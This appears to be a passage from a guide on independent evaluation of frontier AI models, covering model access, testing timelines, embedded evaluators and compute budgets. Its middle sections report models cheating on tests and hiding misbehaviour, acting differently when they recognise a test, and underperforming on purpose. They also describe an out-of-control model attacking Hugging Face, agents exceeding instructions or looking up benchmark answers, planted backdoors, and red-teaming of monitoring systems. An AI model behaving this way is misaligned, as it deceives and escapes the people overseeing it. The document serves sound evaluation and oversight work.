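Thurnherr and colleagues consider how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons by explaining information that is already public. One suitable method is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The study needs biologists, but it requires little technical skill and no secret information. It also requires no special access to the model unless the developer plans to release the weights. They recommend that governments fund several third parties to develop such studies, and perhaps also require companies to develop some that others can verify. They would keep tests for detailed instructions on advanced weapons inside government, because that work could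 involve classified information and would need deep access to the model.

A university with a biology department would pass the first step for the uplift study and do well on independence in the second. It would probably do worse on speed, since ethics approval and recruitment take time. The authors assume that an uplift study is fairly cheap, which is doubtful if participants have to spend weeks in a laboratory. Some of the authors work at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could benefit from public funding for third parties. The framework is still useful for a grant application, because it makes a group explain why it should do the work rather than a company or a government institute.

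### Testing models that are already out of date

The most common failure in academic evaluation is to test an old or weak model and draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how far behind the academic literature is. They registered their plan in advance and searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, which produced 112,303 candidates. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and identified 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

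For each paper, the researchers compared the most capable model tested with the best model available to the public when the test took place, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. The best available score was rising by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the typical paper was about ten months behind at testing, not counting any delay in publication. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year, and was largest in education and smallest in scientific reasoning.

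The claims in these papers often went beyond what was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, and this became more common over time. Many models can reason at length before answering, which may change their results considerably. Of the papers on such models with full text available, only 21.2% reported whether this feature was on.

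The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. For the other papers, the researchers assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, and the median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on that guess. If they assumed no delay, the gap rose to 14.84 points, and if they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Researchers who record the date may be more careful in other ways too, so the figure for the whole literature could well be higher.

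The study has other weaknesses. Many researchers wrote only "ChatGPT", which the study usually counted as GPT-3.5, an early and weak version. A more careful reading of those papers reduced the median gap to 9.01 points. For most papers the AI model had only the abstract, and the search probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the areas the study's researchers checked. Almost any paper that leaves out the best model will show some gap, so a gap statistically different from zero means little. The widening of the gap is more informative, and it also appeared on two other scales of capability.

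The study also does not show that any particular result was wrong, since a result from a model behind the frontier can still be true. The researchers had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. This counts against the suspicion that sceptics get their results by choosing old models.

Two other studies measured how old models were when papers about them were published, rather than how capable the models were. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average lag between a model's release and a paper about it rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili,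 2026) examined 1,845 publications in several fields and found a median model age of 474 days. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

Most of the delay between a model's release and the publication of a study of it comes before submission to the journal that publishes it. In the articles for which Gabashvili had dates, the model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Some of those manuscripts may already have been rejected elsewhere. Even so, a group would usually gain more by starting with a newer model and writing faster than by finding a quicker journal.

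### Making a result last

The best way to keep results current is to make the test easy to repeat. A group can publish code that runs on a new model by changing one setting, and set aside money to run it again after major releases. If the test is scored automatically, the human baseline, which is the expensive part, doesn't have to be measured again each time and can stay useful after the original models are replaced. A test in which experts must grade every answer is harder to keep current, and the group should plan for that before it starts.

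Gabashvili suggests publishing earlier and in versions. A group could post its first results as a preprint and add new models to later versions while the journal reviews the paper. In her data, the models in preprints were a median of 218 days old. Groups that post preprints may differ from those that don't, however, so posting early may not fully explain that figure.

The group should also choose models that match the claim it wants to make. Testing an old or cheap model is reasonable if hospitals or schools use it, but one cheap model's failure doesn't show that "AI cannot diagnose this disease." To make a claim about the best AI available, the group has to test the best model it can get. Adding an older one would show readers how quickly the result is changing. Findings that a model can do something tend to last longer than findings that it can't, because later models can usually do what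 earlier ones could and may also succeed where those failed. Findings about safeguards and tendencies can become outdated either way, because a company can change both in an update.

Finally, the paper must specify what the claim covers. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI and consider three items essential: the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the best models or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these takes about two sentences. Their separate specification for the checklist has a different list of essentials, including the date of the test. A group should report all of these and put the model's name in the abstract, where most readers will look for it.

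## Getting enough access to the model and the company

Someone with a public account sees little more than a model's finished answers. The company has to provide anything else, such as the full reasoning behind an answer or the results of its own tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a company can offer into access to the model, information about it, and time. This scheme was meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it suits most evaluations. A group can use it to write a request that the company can answer item by item.

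Companies hesitate because most of these items give outsiders a new way to do damage, by accident or on purpose. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps those risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

### From a public account to the company's files

An ordinary account is enough to test how well a product serves its users. It is poorly suited to testing what the underlying model can do, because filters may block an answer the model could have given, and usage limits may prevent enough repetitions for a reliable result. Even public access carries some risk for the company, since anyone who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

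A version with fewer safeguards helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it wouldn't. The company can supply a helpful-only model, or let the evaluator switch off the separate filters that screen questions and answers. But a dishonest evaluator could use the same version to plan a cyberattack.

A model may fail a task it is able to do, without refusing, because it misread the instructions or underperformed on purpose. Its reasoning traces can help to show which happened. Hurel and colleagues count these traces among the outputs that a competitor could exploit for distillation.

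Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. At about the same level of access, a company may share log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question three times in ten, an evaluator who sees only the answers must ask many times to discover this, but one who sees the log-probabilities can get the figure almost at once. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. The risk is presumably smaller if the evaluator works on a separate copy that no customer will use.

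The next level is access to the inside of the model, meaning its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input). With these, an evaluator can investigate whether a model that gives a false answer internally represents it as false. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for such methods on the grounds that an evaluator should establish why a model behaves as it does, as well as how. Apollo Research (2026) later added that a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

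Giving evaluators a copy of a model's weights creates a risk of theft, and a leak is practically irreversible. In February 2023 Meta distributed its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company can lower the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work on them through an interface.

Access to internal documents and staff helps an evaluator judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence. Information from the company can also provide most of the evidence for an evaluation. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests. But knowledge of a company's training methods could help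 a rival build a similar model, and evaluators who work with several companies might accidentally pass it on.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what each would involve. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

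| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off | System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Methods of internal tests, tool settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
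| AL3 | Activations, training with the evaluator's own objective, direct access to the filters | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Even AL1 gives much more access than a public account, so most university groups work below the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 today without much security risk.

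The match with the Code is their own reading, and they accept that others may read the Code differently. The match also depends partly on what companies were known to have done by January 2026. If best practice means whatever companies already do, the standard will rise only when some of them offer more than they have to.

Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but define them differently. They put raw reasoning traces and system prompts in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A group that asks for "AL1 access" could therefore get less than it expected, so it would do better to list the items it needs.

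RUSI's main contribution is its Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to seven security risks, such as model theft and stolen passwords, and to one outcome, the use of a model to cause harm. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without the access, medium if the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. For example, the ability to read a model's internals is rated high for theft, and access to training data is rated high for rebuilding the model's abilities. Ordinary queries are rated high for attempts to get round safeguards but only medium for theft.

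The matrix came out of three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Companies disclose few incidents, so the ratings are informed opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The matrix can still help a university see which concerns its request will raise and offer a remedy for each. Many of the remedies are standard computer security practices, such as using hardware security keys, setting passwords to expire when the project ends, and giving evaluators only the access their test requires.

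### Routes open to a university

A group that downloads an open-weight model gets most of the model access that AL3 offers, without asking anyone. Most of the research showing the value of looking inside models has used open-weight models. But the group usually won't have the training data or the company's internal reports. Its findings may also not hold for a closed model that was trained differently.

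Large open-weight models are also hard to run on a university's own machines, but shared research infrastructure can help. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, hosts such models and lets researchers read and alter their activations remotely.

Researcher access programmes are the main official route to closed models. Some companies give researchers free credit, which makes testing cheaper but doesn't give them deeper access to the models. OpenAI went further in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. It covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help groups that study medical advice or political bias.

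Government institutes have had much better access than a university could negotiate alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards and explained how these work and what their known weaknesses are. A university could contribute to such work by agreement with an institute, for example by seconding a specialist or supplying a test, but it might not be able to publish everything it learned.

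The last route is a partnership with an established evaluator such as METR, which can run a university's test on unreleased models. Evaluators also use some outside work this way without a formal partnership. For example, one of METR's recent tests is a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The result on this test was one of METR's main reasons for concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026).

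### Testing without permission

Researchers without an agreement risk having their accounts closed, because a safety test may require them to provoke bad behaviour that the company's terms forbid. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) writes that many companies block certain requests and limit their models to stop researchers from finding problems. That motive is hard to establish from outside, because the same limits also hinder ordinary misuse.

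In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith testing. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers followed the rules for reporting what they found. An independent body could help decide who qualified.

Progress since then has been limited. Trusted Access for Cyber protects some of this work, but only in cybersecurity and only for people OpenAI has vetted. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues still listed safe-harbour provisions among the terms that developers and evaluators should include in their contracts. Such terms would help invited evaluators, but Longpre and colleagues also wanted to protect uninvited ones. Until companies offer a general safe harbour, a university group should ask for written permission before attacking a model's safeguards.

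### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators, like companies, have information to protect. Many keep some test questions private to prevent contamination, but running them through a company's interface sends them to the company's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this two-sided problem mutual privacy.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also discuss technical remedies for both sides. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer's hardware, could run a company's model on an evaluator's questions without either party seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Neither is ready for routine use, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both need to become more efficient for large computations, and enclaves still require everyone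 to be online at once.

Apollo Research proposes a simpler solution, in which an independent third party examines the sensitive details of a training run and reports only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, as they do with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

The evaluator's security matters too. METR's *Updates* page discloses two incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A university department with shared servers and frequent visitors would have to convince a company that it could protect sensitive material as well as METR did.

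### How long evaluators get before release

Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Evaluators have rarely had that long. miclchen compiled the published figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the results by hand. The September 2026 figures in the table are from METR's reports on Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In the Opus 5.5 report, METR (2026) describes running five tasks.

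| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
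| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because some count the days of testing and others the days between access and release. Many evaluators publish no figure, including METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, access to GPT-5 seems to have been the most generous, since METR had a first checkpoint four weeks before release.

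According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a new test, build a harness for the model or repeat a run that went wrong. Apollo Research, for example, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, for a release on 5 February. Apollo judged that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American think tank IAPS, names METR, Apollo and CAISI among the evaluators that still lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

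Extra days of access do not solve every problem, because evaluators have to build hard tasks before the model arrives. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because it did not have enough hard tasks ready to run. Deeper access, such as access to log-probabilities, can also save time.

Longer windows also have drawbacks. The company's staff must support the evaluators for longer, the release may slip, and the model may change in the meantime, so the version evaluated may differ from the one customers use. On 9 November 2026, METR published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

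### The case for working inside the company

Even a long test of the final checkpoint can come too late, as METR acknowledged when it tested GPT-5. METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risk.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by an OpenAI model that was out of its developer's control, made the argument concrete. METR helped to investigate, working on company laptops and reading thousands of logs, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Apollo noted that the behaviour arose long before release, so a test just before release would have come too late. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that, from late August, a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. METR's president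 gave written testimony to the US Senate about the attack and similar risks across the industry.

The incident is good evidence that outsiders need to look earlier, but weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff had all the access they could want and did not prevent it.

One response is to test more often. Britain's AI institute, UK AISI, suggests testing when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, after major updates such as new tools, and when advances elsewhere might bring out new abilities in the model. An evaluator could do much of this testing without working on site at the company.

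Other questions require an evaluator inside the company. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it learned that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model seemed to behave much better, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test could not rule out the second explanation, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

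Two short visits with such access each found new vulnerabilities that nobody could have discovered by questioning a released model. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

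Anthropic gives METR this kind of access continuously. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about a role as an evaluator.

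Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

METR's two reports on Anthropic in November 2026 show how access affects an evaluation. For the first, on Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early snapshot of the model through an interface and received some information from Anthropic. The second, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, covered the same snapshot but drew on much more internal information. The first report referred readers to the second for METR's broader view.

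*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. The article, published by the American think tank Brookings three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, asked how to ensure that the new access would produce useful results. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this question matters. METR had more access than most evaluators get, but could not produce a reliable time horizon because the model cheated so often. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR instead based its overall judgement on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress.

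Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat, since other researchers cannot see the same documents or rerun the same experiments. Anyone can repeat a university's public test, but only on models that are already available. If embedded evaluators ran such tests on models still in training, other researchers could at least check the method, and could repeat the test once the model was released.

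## Computing cost and sample size

Once a group has access to the models it wants to test, the bill depends on four numbers:

cost = models × tasks × repeats × price per run

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Testing five models on 200 tasks, with three attempts at each task, takes 3,000 runs, which cost $30 at one cent a run and $30,000 at $10 a run. The numbers of tasks and repeats also determine how precise the result is, so a group has to work out the statistics and the cost together.

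### How agents changed the price

AI companies charge for every token a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for one of the strongest public models. At these prices, reading a 500-token exam question and writing a 1,000-token answer costs about four cents.

An agent takes many steps to do one task, such as opening a file, running a command and using the result to choose the next step. At each step the harness usually sends the model the whole history of the run, so the model processes the early steps repeatedly. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has processed about 2.5 million tokens in total, which costs $20 at Fable 5.2's price. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost.

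With caching, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that its servers have kept from an earlier step. If caching works perfectly, reading costs about $1.30 in this example instead of $20, not counting any charge for storing the text.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) details what agents cost in practice. The project, run from Princeton University, tested nine models with different harnesses on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Model prices ranged from $15 per million tokens read for Claude Opus 4.1 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers' software ran the tests on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once, which cut the time from weeks to hours, and logged every action and its cost. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or roughly $1.84 each.

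Costs varied widely around that average. Running one model on the cheapest benchmark, a set of data-analysis tasks called ScienceAgentBench, cost $13 on average. The most expensive, Online Mind2Web, cost more than $450 on average. The researchers left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that run to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

Higher spending often did not improve scores. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer left its accuracy the same or made it worse.

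The researchers also had an AI tool search the logs of some benchmarks. It found agents looking up the benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. It also found that the standard agent for a customer-service benchmark had some of the benchmark's tasks in its prompt. The researchers had to throw out those results after paying for them, which is a good reason to keep part of any budget in reserve.

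Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects more recent figures. A single run of one agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, cost $2,829 before caching and got 28.5% of the answers right. A different agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. A separate project, Exgentic, spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. A group therefore needs to run its own set-up on ten or twenty tasks first and estimate the full cost from that, rather than from a benchmark's published price.

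### Token budgets

Evaluators can save money by limiting how many tokens an agent may use on each task, but this can lower the score. When a run reaches the limit, the evaluator records a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded with more tokens.

OpenAI recommends treating a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising at the budget limit, since a larger budget might raise the score further. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, performance was still rising even after a tenfold increase in the token budget had raised it by up to 59%.

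A low token limit does the most harm on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on an hour-long task. One of its tests simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The limit also changes how capable the best models look. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of the hacking tasks they could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

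Higher token limits are affordable for a single run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. However, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

Not every benchmark needs such budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, most of them at the institute, compared scores at the usual published limit with scores at a much higher one:

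| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

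The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The method was also generous, because a model could submit many answers and got credit for its best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Someone using a model on a real problem rarely has the answer key, so the smaller figure is more realistic. Still, the results suggest that a group studying medical advice can keep its limit low, while a group studying mathematics or hacking probably needs a higher one.

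One set of long runs can also provide the results for every lower token limit. The evaluator records how many tokens the agent had used when it solved each task, then counts the tasks solved by one million tokens, two million and so on. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget in advance. But the resulting curve still shows whether performance has levelled off, and it requires no extra runs.

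### Sampling error

A model that gets 100 of 200 tasks right scores 50%, but it would probably score slightly differently on another 200 tasks of the same kind, just as a repeated opinion poll gives slightly different numbers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies the standard statistics of polls and experiments to this problem.

The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is

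standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. With a score of 50% on 200 tasks, this gives √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so here it runs from 43% to 57%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Comparing two models is harder, because both scores are uncertain. If each model is tested on 200 tasks and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call the test's power. To meet both standards, the real gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points. The comparison could easily miss a gap of 5 or 10 points.

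Giving both models the same tasks improves this at no cost. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so some of the luck in choosing the tasks cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task. The formula becomes

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 5 points to 3.5, and the smallest gap the comparison reliably detects falls from 14 points to about 10.

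Detecting small gaps takes far more tasks than most academic benchmarks have. Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gap, and recommends at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. Miller's example mistakenly reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third for a correlation of 0.5. The paper's own formula reduces it by half, which would lower the number of questions to about 727. But the example also assumes that the evaluator knows the model's exact chance of success on each question. If each model instead attempts each task once and either passes or fails, as in the 200-task example, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,200 tasks.

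These formulas treat every task as independent. If a group translates 200 questions into ten languages, the resulting 2,000 questions provide much less information than 2,000 independent ones, because a model that can't answer a question in English will probably fail in Spanish too. Miller found that accounting for related questions nearly doubled the standard error on a multilingual mathematics test and tripled it on a test with many questions about each passage of text.

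### What repeats can and cannot reduce

A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Sampling error therefore comes from both the group's choice of tasks and random variation in the model's results on each task. Repeating the tasks reduces only the error from random variation.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and random variation between attempts accounts for two-thirds of the variance. With 200 tasks and an average score of 50%, a second attempt at each task cuts the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.9, and four attempts cut it to 2.5. Further attempts can't bring it below 2.0. Running 800 different tasks once each takes as many runs as four attempts at 200 tasks, but gives a standard error of 1.8 points.

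So new tasks are more useful than repeated runs of the same tasks, but a group often has none to add, because experts have to write and check them. The experts' time can cost more than the runs.

Some groups try to remove the randomness in a model's answers by setting its temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token every time. Miller advises against this. The setting changes what the group wanted to measure, since a task that the model would pass 60% of the time can become a certain pass. In one of the paper's examples, it also triples the variance between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately, groups can use log-probabilities to remove the randomness without changing the model's behavior.

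Measuring reliability requires repeated runs. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) tested three open-weight models five times on each of 40 accounting tasks from the construction industry. The best model passed 67% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 38% on all five. Results varied between attempts even though the temperature was zero. The 38% should matter more to a company that wants software to run its payroll every week. Forty tasks were enough to show this drop, but too few to rank the three models.

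### A $10,000 budget

The table applies all this to a budget of $10,000. The first three rows use the Princeton project's average of $1.84 a run. The last three use $10 a run, the institute's average for long hacking runs on frontier models, which is also plausible for current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, the 50-step run described earlier would cost about $27 without caching if the model also wrote 25,000 tokens. Caching could reduce that to about $5, since OpenAI charges $1 per million cached tokens.

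| Price per run | Models | Tasks | Repeats | Runs | Cost | Smallest gap reliably detected between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.84 | 5 | 200 | 4 | 4,000 | $7,360 | 7.0 points |
| $1.84 | 2 | 200 | 10 | 4,000 | $7,360 | 6.3 points |
| $1.84 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 4,000 | $7,360 | 3.6 points |
| $10 | 4 | 200 | 1 | 800 | $8,000 | 9.9 points |
| $10 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 800 | $8,000 | 8.1 points |
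| $10 | 2 | 400 | 1 | 800 | $8,000 | 7.0 points |

The last column assumes that scores are near 50%, that the models' single-run results have a correlation of 0.5, and that luck accounts for a third of the variance. Luck can't account for more than half at that correlation, because one model's luck is independent of the other's. A group should replace these assumptions with figures from a pilot. Every row leaves at least $2,000 for that pilot and for runs that go wrong.

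At $1.84 a run, $10,000 is enough for a respectable study. A group could compare five models and detect a gap of 7 points, or compare two models and detect a gap of less than 4 points if it had 1,000 tasks. At $10 a run, $10,000 is enough to compare two models only if the group expects a fairly large difference, and the five-model study would cost $40,000.

Five models make ten possible pairs, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The group should therefore name its main comparison before it sees any results.

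### Spending less

Choosing the main comparison in advance also saves money. If a group mainly wants to know whether a new model gives safer medical advice than its predecessor, those two models should get most of the runs, and the other three can attempt each task once for context. If the group doesn't yet know which models matter, it can test all of them cheaply and then study the best two in depth. It should use fresh tasks for the second stage, because luck probably raised the best scores a little in the first.

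Evaluators can also save money by choosing informative tasks. A task that every model passes costs as much as any other but doesn't show which model is better. Examiners use item response theory to design tests, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted its formula for ability and difficulty to tendencies. In the original formula, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.02 when it is 98%. A task the model has a 50% chance of passing therefore gives nearly three times as much information as one it has a 90% chance of passing.

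To choose a smaller set of tasks, a group needs results from earlier models to estimate how hard each task is. It then keeps the tasks whose difficulty matches the models it wants to compare. The smaller set is good for ranking models, but its raw scores mean little by themselves, because leaving out the easiest and hardest tasks pushes every score towards the middle. The set also goes out of date as models improve and tasks of middling difficulty become easy.

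A group can also stop runs early. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, noticed that an agent's success or failure is often obvious well before it finishes. In one 45-step run, the agent fixed the bug at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing its fix. The researchers trained two small programs on more than 21,000 past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The programs check each step of a new run, and when either is confident enough, it ends the run and records the predicted result. To make the test fair, the researchers never trained the programs on runs from the agent being evaluated.

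Hugging Face gathered the savings that researchers have reported for other methods, and the contrast between simple questions and agents is stark:

| Type of test | Method | Reported saving | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers (HELM) | Less testing per model | 100 to 200 times less computing | Nearly the same ranking |
| Questions and answers (MMLU) | Item response theory | 100 questions instead of 14,000 | About 2% error |
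| Agents | Only tasks that 30–70% of past attempts passed | 2 to 3.5 times less | Ranking preserved |
| Agents | EarlyEval | 13–26% of steps | Scores change by 1 to 2 points on average |
| Tests that involve training a model | No general method | Almost none | – |

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink partly because they are already small. One that the Princeton project used has only 45 tasks, and another has 50. Results also vary more from run to run and depend heavily on the harness, so a few tasks represent the rest less reliably.

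EarlyEval's error of one or two points is small compared with the sampling error on 200 tasks, so the method looks worthwhile for an established benchmark. But a university with a new benchmark has no past runs to train it on. The method is also poorly suited to testing the best a model can do. The UK institute found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, and a program trained to stop runs that seem likely to fail might well stop some of these successful runs too early.

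### Six models for $363

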